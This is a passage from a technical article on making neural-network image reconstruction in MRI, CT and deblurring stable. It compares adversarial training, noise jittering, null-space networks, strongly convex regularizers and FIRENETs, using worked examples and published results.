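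Training on varied sampling may still help a network cope with a change of sampling rate. Deep MRI, which was trained this way, was the only one of five networks that kept improving with more measurements. But its architecture also differs from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training comes from image classification. At each step, an attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network, and training then adjusts the network to give the right answer despite it. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, adapted this method to inverse problems. Their objective is to choose Ψ to minimise the average over the training images of

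‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖² + λ max ‖Ψ(Ax + e) − x‖²,

where the maximum runs over all perturbations e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. The first term rewards accuracy on clean data, the second rewards accuracy under attack, and λ sets the balance.

Raj and colleagues perturb the measurements, whereas Antun and colleagues perturbed the image in most cases. Raj and colleagues justify their choice with an example of the same form as the earlier one with two unknowns. A perturbation of the image's second coordinate keeps its original size because it passes through both A and its inverse. The same perturbation of the measurements passes only through the inverse, which makes it 100 times larger. An attacker who can only perturb the image would miss this instability.

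Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation because each image needs its own gradient search in every round of training. Raj and colleagues therefore trained a second network, G, to generate a perturbation directly from y. Training alternates between adjusting G to increase the reconstruction error, with a penalty on perturbations that are too large, and adjusting Ψ to reduce the error. The team used only clean data at first, because attacks on an untrained network made the training diverge. They also divided each batch of 128 images into four parts and updated G separately on each part, which produced stronger attacks.

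Gottschling and colleagues regard adversarial training as another way of enlarging the training set and raise the same objection to it. The example with two unknowns shows when this objection holds. The signals (1, 0) and (1, 1) have measurements 0.01 apart. If the attacks have size at most 0.004, the attacked measurements of the two signals stay at least 0.002 apart. A decoder can then fit every attacked example perfectly by staying constant around each measurement and changing only in the gap between them. Its Lipschitz constant is at least 500, compared with a minimum of 100 for a decoder that fits only the clean data. This decoder is unaffected by attacks up to the size used in training but is more sensitive to slightly larger ones.

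With attacks larger than 0.005, the same attacked measurement can come from either signal, so no decoder can fit both. If the attacks can be as large as 0.01, minimising the average worst-case squared error gives a decoder that returns the midpoint (1, 0.5) for both signals. This decoder is stable, but its error on each signal is 0.5.

For linear decoders, Raj and colleagues solved a simplified problem exactly. They assumed signals with mean zero and identity covariance, and a single perturbation shared by all signals. The best decoder is then the pseudoinverse of A with its largest amplification factors replaced by a smaller common value. If A has singular values 1 and 0.01 and λ = 1, the factor of 100 becomes

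0.01/(0.01² + ε²/2).

This is about 67 for ε = 0.01, where the decoder recovers 67% of the second coordinate, and about 2 for ε = 0.1, where it recovers 2%. Adversarial training thus weakens the response along a near-kernel direction without being given the singular values, but it suppresses the signal in that direction along with the noise.

A simulation with 20 unknowns and 10 measurements confirmed the formula. Two singular values were lowered to 0.001 and 0.0001, so that the pseudoinverse would amplify some perturbations 10,000 times. A linear network trained on the simplified problem learned a matrix within 2.4% of the theoretical one, with a condition number of about 19.

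The main experiments used nonlinear networks on handwritten digits, with 100 measurements of each 784-pixel image, and on photographs of faces, with 1,000 measurements of each 12,288-value image. The measurement operators were either random Gaussian matrices, with condition numbers near 2, or random parts of a cosine transform, with condition numbers of 8.9 for digits and 7.9 for faces. The comparison included ordinary training, a penalty on large weights and a method that limits the Lipschitz constant of each layer. The final test used attacks found by gradient search.

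Adversarial training gave the lowest worst-case error in all four settings, but the curves suggest that it helped in two different ways. With the Gaussian matrices, its advantage was already there without any attack and stayed roughly constant as the attacks grew. The network had become more accurate, but its error still rose about as fast as the other methods' errors. With the cosine matrices, all the methods had similar errors on clean data, and the gap widened as the attacks grew, as one would expect if adversarial training had made the network more stable.

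Both kinds of matrix had the same number of measurements, so their kernels had the same dimension. The contrast therefore suggests that the small nonzero singular values are responsible, which is consistent with the linear theory. A condition number of 9 is still small compared with that of deblurring.

### Adding noise during training

Jittering is much simpler. Each time training uses an example, it adds new random noise to the measurements and leaves the target image unchanged.

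The example with two unknowns is small enough to calculate the result exactly. Let the signals (1, 0) and (1, 1) be equally likely, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the measurement. Both signals have the same first coordinate, so only the second coordinate of the noisy measurement, u, helps to tell them apart. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−u²/(2σ²)) for the first signal and exp(−(u − 0.01)²/(2σ²)) for the second. The least-squares decoder returns the probability-weighted average of the two signals, here (1, p(u)), where

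p(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.01(u − 0.005)/σ²)).

The function p is an S-shaped curve. It is steepest at u = 0.005, halfway between the two clean measurements, where its slope is 0.01/(4σ²). On clean data, the decoder's error is 1/(1 + exp(0.00005/σ²)) for both signals. The table also gives the largest error that a perturbation of the measurement can cause.

| Training noise σ | Steepest slope | Error on clean data | Worst error, perturbation up to 0.002 | Worst error, perturbation up to 0.01 |
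|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 400 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.119 | 0.231 | 0.881 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.378 | 0.426 | 0.622 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.505 |

More noise makes the decoder flatter and less accurate. With σ = 0.05, the error is as small as the slope allows, since any decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has an error of at least 0.495 on one of the two signals. With σ = 0.005, the decoder has a slope of 100 and some error on clean data, while a straight line between the two clean measurements has the same slope and no error on clean data. A little noise can even produce a decoder four times steeper than this line, as the first row shows.

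The last two columns show that jittering reduces the worst-case error only when the perturbations are large enough. For perturbations smaller than 0.005, half the distance between the two measurements, the decoder trained with the least noise has the smallest worst-case error, and above 0.005 the order reverses. The right amount of training noise therefore depends on how large the perturbations will be.

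Rare signals again degrade the most. If (1, 1) represents an image with a lesion and makes up a tenth of the training examples, the decoder reconstructs the lesion at 45% of its true strength when σ = 0.005 and at about 10% when σ = 0.05.

Jittering, which adds noise to the measurements during training, has no effect when the difference between two signals lies exactly in the kernel. Both signals produce the same measurements, so the least-squares decoder returns their average at every noise level.

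Trained networks show the same trade-off between accuracy and stability. In the 2023 revision of their paper, Gottschling and colleagues compare three versions of the unrolled network ItNet, basing the comparison on an experiment by Genzel and colleagues that used the same network. All three versions were trained on the same images, but with no noise, low noise or high noise in the measurements. The scan kept about 17% of the Fourier coefficients. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable under worst-case perturbations. The one trained with high noise was the most stable and the least accurate, and the one trained with low noise fell in between. Genzel and colleagues had also seen a network trained without noise break down.

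### When noise works as well as attacks

Jittering takes little more computation than ordinary training, so it would be useful to know when it can replace adversarial training. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, answered this for a simple case. They studied denoising, where A is the identity, for random Gaussian signals in a known subspace of dimension d. They sought the linear decoder with the smallest average worst-case squared error under perturbations of norm at most ε.

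The best decoder, among symmetric linear ones and for large d, projects the measurement onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a number α. Let the expected squared norm of the signal be 1 and that of the ordinary measurement noise within the subspace be b². For ε < 1,

α = (1 − εb/√(1 + b² − ε²))/(1 + b²).

If ε is 1 or more, the perturbation can cancel the whole signal, and the best decoder returns zero.

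For b = 0.4, α is 0.86 without perturbations and 0.68 with attacks of size ε = 0.5. The smaller α raises the mean squared error on unattacked data from 0.138 to 0.176, an increase of just over a quarter.

Jittering also leads to a projection followed by multiplication by a single number. Extra noise makes this number smaller, so one can choose the noise level to make it equal to α, and the two training methods then give the same decoder. For b = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, this requires jitter with a root mean square norm of about 0.55 within the subspace, close to the size of the attack.

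For a general A, one noise level may not be enough. Write s for a singular value of A restricted to the subspace. The linear decoder that minimises the jittered error multiplies the corresponding part of the data by

s/(s² + ν),

where ν is the ratio of noise variance, including the jitter, to signal variance. With ν = 0.0001, a component with s = 1 comes back almost unchanged, and one with s = 0.01 comes back at half strength. The jitter therefore acts most strongly on the directions that A records weakly.

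The worst-case optimum has the same form, but its multipliers are generally slightly different, and no single ν matches them all. Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for this optimum, and their simulations support it. If all the singular values are equal, jittering is still optimal. Otherwise it is typically suboptimal, though the gap was small in their simulations.

The proven case has no kernel, and equal nonzero singular values also rule out near-kernel directions within the subspace. Jittering therefore has its strongest theoretical support where the kernel doesn't cause instability. When A records some signals much more weakly than others, the theory no longer guarantees that training with noise can replace training with attacks.

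Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-Nets to remove noise from photographs, reverse a Gaussian blur and reconstruct fastMRI knee images from a quarter of the single-coil data. The attacks had norms of up to about 55% of the measurements' norm for photographs and 17% for MRI. They chose the jitter level for each task by searching on validation data.

With ordinary training, the denoising network was fairly robust, and the deblurring and MRI networks were more sensitive. Jittering matched adversarial training on denoising, with a smaller error on clean images. On deblurring and MRI, jittering made the networks considerably more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than adversarial training did. This agrees with the linear theory, although the theory doesn't cover U-Nets.

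Adversarial training multiplies the computation by roughly the number of steps in the search for each attack. Jittering avoids this extra computation, but finding the right noise level takes several training runs. Jittering also tends to produce smoother images under large perturbations, most noticeably in deblurring. A related method that penalises the network's derivatives directly gave similar robustness with less smoothing, but took more computation than jittering.

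Jittering has not worked in every test. Krainovic and colleagues cite a study by Gandikota and colleagues in which DeepWiener, a deblurring network, remained sensitive to attacks after training with noise. That study limited the attacks by their largest change to any single pixel instead of by their Euclidean norm. It also used constant noise levels, whereas Krainovic and colleagues matched the noise to the expected attack. Either difference could explain the result.

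### Adding noise after training

The 2020 and 2023 versions of *The troublesome kernel* discuss random noise at different stages. The 2020 version lists it among the remedies that are unlikely to work, while the 2023 revision calls it a "simple way to balance stability and accuracy".

In 2020, Gottschling and colleagues argued that if a decoder has learned to separate two signals with nearly equal measurements, the perturbations that damage its reconstructions fill a whole ball. Adding a little noise to one damaging perturbation therefore usually produces another. They tested an already trained AUTOMAP decoder with three worst-case perturbations of increasing size, adding to each a random perturbation half as large. The reconstructions remained poor.

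The high dimension of AUTOMAP's input helps to explain this result. The input has about 9,800 Fourier coefficients, and in that many dimensions a random vector typically has only about 1% of its length along any given direction. Noise half as large as the designed perturbation therefore typically cancels at most about 0.5% of it.

If training noise is large enough to blur the difference between two measurements, the decoder can no longer fit both signals closely. The 2020 argument assumes a decoder that separates the two signals, so it does not apply in this case. But training with noise does not guarantee stability. AUTOMAP was unstable even though its training data contained noise, and in the example with two unknowns, the decoder has a slope of 400 after training with noise of σ = 0.0025.

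Randomised smoothing is a more useful way to add noise after training. It runs a trained classifier on many noisy copies of an input and averages the outputs, which makes the averaged classifier provably robust to perturbations within a certain radius. Krainovic and colleagues describe the method as very successful for classifiers.

The same averaging would also stabilise a decoder. If a decoder switches abruptly from (1, 0) to (1, 1) at u = 0.005, averaging its output over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ reduces its steepest slope to 1/(σ√(2π)). For σ = 0.05, the slope is about 8 and the error on clean data is 0.46, again about the smallest that such a slope allows. Averaging needs no retraining, but the network must run many times for every scan.

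## Kernel-aware learning

Jittering and adversarial training make a network flatter without using A directly. In the January 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues called for a more specific property, kernel awareness. Loosely speaking, a decoder lacks this property if it approximately recovers two signals whose difference lies in or near the kernel. They called this the "cardinal sin" of a recovery method and predicted that remedies that do not enforce some kind of kernel awareness will leave a decoder prone to instability.

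Gottschling and colleagues set this requirement but give no training algorithm that meets it. Their main example of a kernel-aware method is sparse regularization under the robust null space property. They only express the hope that their results will lead to better ways of designing and training networks.

The requirement can still be put into numbers. Suppose a decoder has Lipschitz constant at most L and recovers x and x′ from noiseless measurements with error at most δ. The triangle inequality gives

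‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2δ + L‖A(x − x′)‖.

The tumour-like spot has norm 0.4 and its measurements have norm 0.0056, so a decoder with L = 5 must have δ of at least 0.186. Its error in one of the two images is therefore at least nearly half the spot's norm.

If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L‖A(x − x′)‖ for every pair x, x′ in the model class, then the map that sends Ax to x has Lipschitz constant at most L on the measurements of the class. Kirszbraun's theorem for Euclidean spaces extends this map to all measurements without increasing L. A stable and exact decoder therefore exists, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to train one. If some pairs violate the inequality, a designer can limit the decoder's Lipschitz constant and accept the error, replace the training targets with signals that lie closer together, or change A.

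### Fitting the data exactly

Many networks use A to enforce data consistency, AΨ(y) = y. Gottschling and colleagues point out that this does not prevent instability. A decoder that recovers x and x′ perfectly is consistent with both measurements, however close Ax and Ax′ are. Searching a set of plausible images for the one that best fits y has the same weakness if the set contains both x and x′.

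If A is ill-conditioned, a decoder that fits every measurement exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant. When the measurement changes by e, the decoder's output must change by some d with Ad = e. If e points along the left singular vector for the smallest nonzero singular value σ, the shortest such d has norm ‖e‖/σ, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1/σ. This bound is only 1 in single-coil MRI. It is 100 in the example where A maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.01·x₂), and the only consistent decoder there is the inverse of A.

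### Null-space networks

Null-space networks, which Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier introduced, build data consistency into the architecture. Jacome, Gualdrón-Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *NPN*, write the decoder as

Ψ(y) = A†y + P·R(A†y).

The decoder is Ψ(y) = A†y + P·R(A†y), where A† is the pseudoinverse of A, P = I − A†A projects onto the kernel of A, and R is a trained network. A†y is the signal of smallest norm that fits the data. Since AP = 0 and AA†y = y for every noiseless measurement, AΨ(y) = y whatever R outputs. The error on a noiseless measurement of x is ‖P·R(A†Ax) − Px‖, so minimizing the squared error trains R to predict the kernel component Px from A†Ax, the part of the signal that A measures.

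The two terms of Ψ are perpendicular. For noiseless measurements y and y′,

‖Ψ(y) − Ψ(y′)‖² = ‖A†(y − y′)‖² + ‖P·R(A†y) − P·R(A†y′)‖².

If R has Lipschitz constant L_R and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of A, the Lipschitz constant of Ψ is at most √(1 + L_R²)/σ. In single-coil MRI, σ is 1, so a bound on L_R gives a stable decoder. The architecture itself does not bound L_R. To recover a brain image both with and without the tumour-like spot, R needs an L_R of at least about 70. If L_R is capped at 5, the output of R can change by at most 0.028 between the two images, or 7% of the spot.

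A† also amplifies noise by a factor of 1/σ along weakly measured directions, and R cannot correct this because P removes everything R returns outside the kernel. If A is invertible, P is zero and training has no effect. Deep decomposition networks, which Jacome and colleagues also describe, add a second network that corrects the part outside the kernel. In one version, the kernel network receives the corrected image instead of A†y. The decoder then no longer fits the data exactly.

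One can also replace the kernel with the generalized null space of Bhadra and colleagues, which includes all directions with singular values of at most 1/τ. If the pseudoinverse omits these directions and P projects onto them, the Lipschitz constant is at most τ√(1 + L_R²). In the example with two unknowns and τ = 10, the decoder ignores the second measurement. It therefore returns the same image for (1, 0) and (1, 1), with an error of at least 0.5 on one of them. This decoder is kernel-aware along the near-kernel direction, but it discards all the information in the measurements about that direction.

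### Predicting part of the kernel component

Jacome and colleagues use a network's prediction of the kernel component as a penalty inside an ordinary reconstruction algorithm. They choose a matrix S with p rows, each perpendicular to the rows of A, and train a network G to predict Sx from the measurements. The reconstruction then minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λh(x) + γ‖G(y) − Sx‖²,

where h is any other regularizer, such as a sparsity penalty. The weight γ controls how closely the image follows the prediction. S usually covers only part of the kernel, so that G can concentrate on the directions that help most.

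S depends on the type of measurement. In MRI, its rows are Fourier rows that the scan skips. For random measurement matrices, the method initialises S by orthogonalisation and then trains it together with G, with extra loss terms to keep S nearly perpendicular to A. In CT, S contains the missing viewing angles. These rows are not in the kernel, because two X-ray paths that cross inside the image share at least one pixel, so their rows are not perpendicular. For deblurring, S emphasises the high frequencies that the blur weakens. The CT and deblurring versions therefore predict poorly measured parts of the signal, which need not lie in the kernel.

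Whether this limits instability again depends on the network. In MRI, if S contains all the unmeasured frequencies and h is absent, the minimiser is A\*y + S\*G(y), which is a null-space network. Its Lipschitz constant can be as large as √(1 + L_G²), where L_G is the Lipschitz constant of G. Jacome and colleagues suggest using spectral normalization, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, to control the prediction error. Training does not otherwise discourage sharp changes in G(y) when y changes slightly.

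The paper's theory concerns the convergence of a plug-and-play algorithm on noiseless data. The algorithm alternates steps towards the data with a trained denoiser. By Theorem 1, the squared error shrinks by a factor ρ each round while the current image is worse than G's prediction. The guarantee requires ρ < 1, but the formula for ρ contains the term (1 + Δ)‖S‖², where Δ ≥ 0 and ‖S‖ is the largest singular value of S. In the MRI design, ‖S‖ is 1, so ρ is at least 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition also fails when A and S together have fewer rows than the image has pixels, because some directions then remain unchanged by both.

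The accuracy results are better. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels for fastMRI knee scans at fourfold acceleration and for face images under a Gaussian blur.

| Method | MRI | Deblurring |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse regularization | 36.86 | 29.27 |
| Sparse regularization with the penalty | 38.16 | 31.77 |
| Plug-and-play | 35.99 | 30.78 |
| Plug-and-play with the penalty | 38.08 | 31.42 |
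| Null-space network | 35.2 | 33.07 |
| Deep decomposition, better version | 33.7 | 33.03 |

The penalty improved every baseline, and in MRI even plain sparse regularization beat the null-space network. With DiffPIR, a diffusion-based method, a very small γ raised the ratio from 31.30 to 31.91, but γ = 0.1 lowered it to 28.98, so the prediction is useful only if its weight suits its error. These figures measure accuracy, not how the reconstructions respond to a designed perturbation. The method also requires training a separate G for every choice of A and S.

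### Bounding the slope

*To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, 2025) uses the triangle inequality to prove that a decoder with error at most η on noiseless data and local Lipschitz constant L has error at most η + L‖e‖ under noise e. A smaller L therefore tightens the bound on the effect of noise, but by the inequality for two signals, it also raises the smallest possible η.

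Limiting the largest singular value of each layer bounds the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network. Activations such as ReLU do not increase distances, so the constant is at most the product of the layers' limits. The true constant may be far below this product, in which case the restriction reduces accuracy more than necessary. In the comparison by Raj and colleagues, a method that limits each layer this way had a higher worst-case error than adversarial training.

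Designers of iterative methods often constrain only the trained denoiser inside the loop, usually to make the method converge. *Momentum-Net*, by Chun, Huang and colleagues, for example, presents an iterative network that is both fast and convergent. Convergence means that the image settles down as the iterations continue with y fixed. Stability concerns how the final image changes with y, so a convergent method can still be unstable.

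The example with two unknowns shows this. Let each round take a step towards the data and then move to the nearest point on the line segment between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second operation has Lipschitz constant 1. The first coordinate is always 1, and the second coordinate c follows

c ← c − 0.01(0.01c − y₂).

When y₂ is between 0 and 0.01, c starts at 0 and converges to 100y₂. The decoder converges for every measurement, and its limit has a slope of 100 in this range. The slope is 0.1 after 10 rounds and 63 after 10,000. An unrolled network with few rounds and a well-behaved denoiser can thus be stable because it stops long before it recovers the weakly measured part, and running it longer makes it more accurate but less stable.

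A stronger condition on the regularizer does guarantee stability. Suppose the decoder minimises ½‖Ax − y‖² + h(x), where h is a trained function that remains convex after one subtracts (μ/2)‖x‖². Such a function is called μ-strongly convex. Let the reconstruction change by d when the measurement changes by e. Combining the conditions for the two minima gives

‖Ad‖² + μ‖d‖² ≤ ‖e‖·‖Ad‖.

Since ‖e‖·‖Ad‖ − ‖Ad‖² is at most ‖e‖²/4, we have ‖d‖ ≤ ‖e‖/(2√μ). The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/(2√μ) for any training data and every A, including those with a nontrivial kernel.

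To guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 5, μ must be 0.01. In the example with two unknowns, the same optimality conditions show that the reconstructions of (1, 0) and (1, 1) are then at most 0.01 apart, whatever h the training finds, so one of them has an error of at least 0.495. A Lipschitz constant of 5 alone would allow them to be 0.05 apart, and the larger error could then be as low as 0.475. In this example, strong convexity therefore limits the slope to a fifth of what the guarantee permits. With strong convexity, two signals whose difference lies exactly in the kernel always have the same reconstruction.

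### Unrolled sparse solvers with guarantees

*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) introduces fast iterative restarted networks (FIRENETs), the clearest attempt to build a kernel-aware network. It starts from the paradox that training algorithms find unstable networks even where stable ones exist, which raises the question of which networks an algorithm can compute. In some cases, a deterministic algorithm can compute a network with K − 2 correct digits from a limited number of training samples, but one more digit requires arbitrarily many. A proof that a good network exists, like the argument from Kirszbraun's theorem above, therefore does not show that an algorithm can compute it.

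Each layer of a FIRENET performs a step of a solver for sparse regularization, and its weights come from A and the wavelet transform instead of training on example images. The lectures *On the barriers of AI and the trade-off between stability and accuracy* (Antun and Colbrook, 2021) list FIRENETs directly after the topic "Achieving Kernel Awareness".

The restarts keep the networks short. Without them, a solver of this type typically has an error proportional to 1/k after k iterations, so a thousandfold reduction takes on the order of a thousand iterations. A restarted solver runs just long enough to halve the error, then starts again from the result with rescaled parameters. Ten such stages reduce the error by a factor of 1,024. The number of layers needed for accuracy ε therefore grows only in proportion to |log ε|, a result that already appears in the preprint *Can stable and accurate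 neural networks be computed?*. The scheme relies on the kernel condition, which ensures that an image that nearly solves the minimisation problem is also close to the true signal. Once the error reaches the level set by the noise and by the signal's distance from sparsity, further stages do not help.

Colbrook and colleagues prove that FIRENETs are stable under certain conditions, and report numerical tests that agree with the proof. According to the summary of the theory in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), one can obtain an accurate and stable network under assumptions such as sparsity in levels. Such signals must also lie away from the kernel of A, because otherwise writing the solver as a network does not help.

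Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock (2022) extend the approach in *NESTANets* to analysis-sparse signals, which become sparse under a transform that need not preserve lengths, such as the one used in total variation. They also unroll an accelerated solver and restart it to keep the network shallow.

In both cases, the prior is sparsity. These networks can compute a sparse reconstruction quickly and with a guarantee, but they cannot use anything specific to brains or knees that the sparse model leaves out. Sparse regularization omitted the tumour-like spot, so an accurate solver for it would too. A FIRENET's kernel awareness comes from a model class chosen in advance, and the network's accuracy on real images depends on how well that class describes them.

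### Ill-conditioned operators without a kernel

Sparse solvers rely on a model class that is separated from the kernel. Evangelista and colleagues instead study operators with a trivial kernel, such as a blur, where instability comes only from small singular values.

They define η as the largest error of a decoder on noiseless measurements. The stability constant C is the largest value of

(‖Ψ(Ax + e) − x‖ − η)/‖e‖

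over all signals x in the class and all nonzero perturbations with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. They call a decoder stable at size ε if C is below 1. C is never larger than the local Lipschitz constant, but it can be much smaller. Because the formula subtracts η, a decoder with a large error on clean data can have a small C even if its output changes considerably.

Their trade-off theorem follows from one comparison. Choose a perturbation e for which Ax + e is also the clean measurement Ax′ of another signal in the class. The decoder's output is within η of x′, so it is at least ‖x′ − x‖ − η from x. Since A has no kernel, x′ − x = A†e, which gives

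C ≥ (‖A†e‖ − 2η)/‖e‖.

If the class contains every vector, e can point along the direction with the smallest singular value σ. For σ < 1, a decoder can then be stable at size ε only if

η > (1/σ − 1)·ε/2.

With σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, η must exceed 0.495. This matches the earlier example, where a decoder with Lipschitz constant 1 had an error of at least 0.495 on one of the two signals. Photographs are a small subset of all vectors, so for a real model class, the strength of the theorem's bound depends on which pairs of images the class contains.

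Evangelista and colleagues propose two remedies, both based on Tikhonov regularization, which in their form minimises ½‖Ax − y‖² + (λ/2)‖x‖² over x. The map from y to the minimiser has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(2√λ), by the argument for strongly convex regularizers. In the first remedy, the regularized neural network (ReNN), the network learns to reproduce the Tikhonov reconstruction of a noisy measurement instead of the true image. The paper uses λ = 0.31, which bounds the slope of these training targets by 0.90. Two signals with nearly equal measurements therefore have nearly equal targets, which removes the conflict that makes ordinary training produce a steep decoder. The method also works without true images.

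The network inherits this stability only to the extent that it copies the Tikhonov decoder accurately on noisy data. The network's stability constant approaches that of the Tikhonov decoder as the largest difference between their outputs goes to zero (Theorem 4.1 of the paper). Training reduces the average difference on a finite set of examples, which doesn't guarantee that the largest difference is small.

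The second remedy is a stabilizer, a few steps of an iterative Tikhonov solver applied to the measurements before they enter the network. If the stabilizer shrinks every perturbation to at most a fraction q of its size and the network has Lipschitz constant L, then C is at most qL. A stabilizer with q = 0.5 followed by a network with L = 10 could still amplify noise fivefold. Stronger smoothing reduces q, but if it gives two signals the same output, the decoder's error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them.

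The experiments used 3,614 grayscale patches of 256 by 256 pixels from photographs, 1,111 of them for testing. The blur was an 11 by 11 Gaussian filter with a variance of 1.3, which leaves about 0.33% of the amplitude of stripes that repeat every two pixels. All the networks had the same U-Net architecture.

Trained without noise, the plain network had η = 8.3 and C = 36.7 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding three solver steps before the network raised η to 16.2 and lowered C to 0.16. Dividing the norms by 256 gives root mean square errors per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the plain network's worst error rose from 0.032 on clean data to 0.40 on noisy data, while the stabilized network's rose from 0.063 to 0.065. Random noise was enough to ruin the plain network's reconstruction of one test image, which had a structural similarity of 0.06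 to the true image, compared with 0.82 for the blurred and noisy input.

Training with noise of standard deviation 0.025 already removed most of this instability. The next table gives the worst error per pixel, calculated from the published values of η and C, with one column for each standard deviation of the test noise.

| Decoder | 0 | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained with noise | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
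| The same with stabilizer | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.142 |
| ReNN | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.113 |
| ReNN with stabilizer | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Tikhonov | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.118 |

At the noise level used in training, the U-Net trained with noise has the smallest worst error, although its C is the largest. The stabilizer gives it a small advantage at noise level 0.060. ReNN has a smaller worst error than the U-Net only at 0.125, five times the training level, where it also slightly outperforms the Tikhonov method it learned from. A low C is therefore a poor guide to choosing a decoder unless one also compares η.

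These tests used random noise and did not search for the worst perturbation. Random noise has only a small component in any one direction, so a decoder can pass these tests even if its output changes sharply along a few near-kernel directions.

### Returning several signals

When two signals fit the data about equally well, a decoder can return both, so it doesn't have to change abruptly between them. In the example with two unknowns, a decoder that returns both (1, 0) and (1, 1) for each of the two measurements has a constant output that always includes the correct signal.

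This decoder's rating depends on how error is measured. The definition of an optimal map uses the distance from the truth to the farthest returned signal, which gives the pair an error of 1 and the midpoint an error of 0.5. If the error is instead the distance to the nearest returned signal, the pair has zero error. The farthest-signal measure suits a user who will pick one of the images without further evidence, while the nearest-signal measure suits a radiologist who can order another scan to decide between them.

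Hauptmann and Öktem describe decoders that map the measurements to the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each signal given the data. They note that this distribution often depends continuously on the data even when the inverse problem is ill-posed in the ordinary sense. Its Lipschitz constant can still be large. In the jittering example, the probability of (1, 1) is the S-shaped curve p, whose steepest slope was 25 for noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 1 for 0.05. The distribution changes sharply with the data only where the assumed noise is small enough for the data to separate the signals.

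An uncertainty map reduces the distribution to one number per pixel, such as the standard deviation. If the candidates are the same image with and without a lesion z, and both are equally likely, the standard deviation at each pixel is half the lesion's brightness there. If the lesion has a probability of 10%, the standard deviation is 30% of that brightness. The map shows where the reconstruction is unreliable, but it doesn't show that all these pixels change together. Showing the two images separately preserves this information.

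The probabilities depend on a prior, which a trained network learns from examples. If no training image contains a certain lesion, every sampled image may lack it and the uncertainty map may show little uncertainty, even though the lesion would fit the data. A trained network that outputs a distribution instead of a single image can also still be unstable, so it is necessary to test how the distribution changes when the measurements change slightly.

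### Choosing measurements that separate the signals

If A maps the difference between two signals to zero, none of these decoders can tell the signals apart unless the model class rules one of them out. Changing A so that it measures the difference can remove this ambiguity. In single-coil MRI, if the scan records a fraction f of the energy of the difference z between two signals, the measurements of z have norm √f·‖z‖. A decoder that recovers both signals exactly therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/√f.

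The scan that mainly samples low frequencies records only about 0.02% of the energy of the tumour-like spot. It would have to record 4% to allow a constant of 5, and 25% to allow a constant of 2. If the shape of the spot is known, its position hardly affects which frequencies can detect it, because moving the spot changes the phases of its Fourier coefficients but not their magnitudes.

The measured difference also has to exceed the noise. At 4%, the measurements of the spot have norm 0.08. If the noise can have a norm above 0.04, the images with and without the spot can produce the same data, so no decoder can reliably tell them apart.

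Measuring extra frequencies takes scanning time. If the number of measurements is fixed, adding some frequencies means dropping others, and the low frequencies usually carry most of an image's energy. A sampling pattern chosen for one kind of lesion can therefore increase the error elsewhere or bring another kind of lesion closer to the kernel. The designer also has to know before the scan which differences matter, while a learned decoder is often attractive because nobody has to specify them.

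### Proofs, tests and lost accuracy

The approaches differ in what researchers have proved about the whole decoder and in how they have tested it.

| Approach | Guarantee | Reported tests | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space network | exact data fit; stability only if the network's Lipschitz constant and A† are bounded | reconstruction accuracy | none required by the architecture; weakly measured details if the slope is capped |
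| Penalty on the kernel component | convergence for noiseless data, under conditions that fail for the MRI design | reconstruction accuracy | none observed with a suitable weight |
| Strongly convex regularizer | Lipschitz constant at most 1/(2√μ) for any A | none considered here | most of any difference along weakly measured directions |
| FIRENETs | stability and accuracy under a kernel condition and sparsity in levels | numerical stability tests | details that the sparse model excludes |
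| ReNN and stabilizers | stability if the network copies its target closely or has a bounded slope | Gaussian noise | clean error of 0.063 to 0.093 instead of 0.032 for the plain network |

Only FIRENETs combine a proof for the whole decoder with numerical tests of its stability, and they take their prior from a sparse model instead of learning it from images. For networks trained on images, a bound on the slope gives the strongest guarantee, but it applies equally to real and false details. The two methods that learn the kernel component have no comparable guarantee, and their accuracy figures cannot replace one. A worst-case search on a null-space network, with and without a limit on L_R, would measure how much of its accuracy depends on steep responses to weakly measured details.
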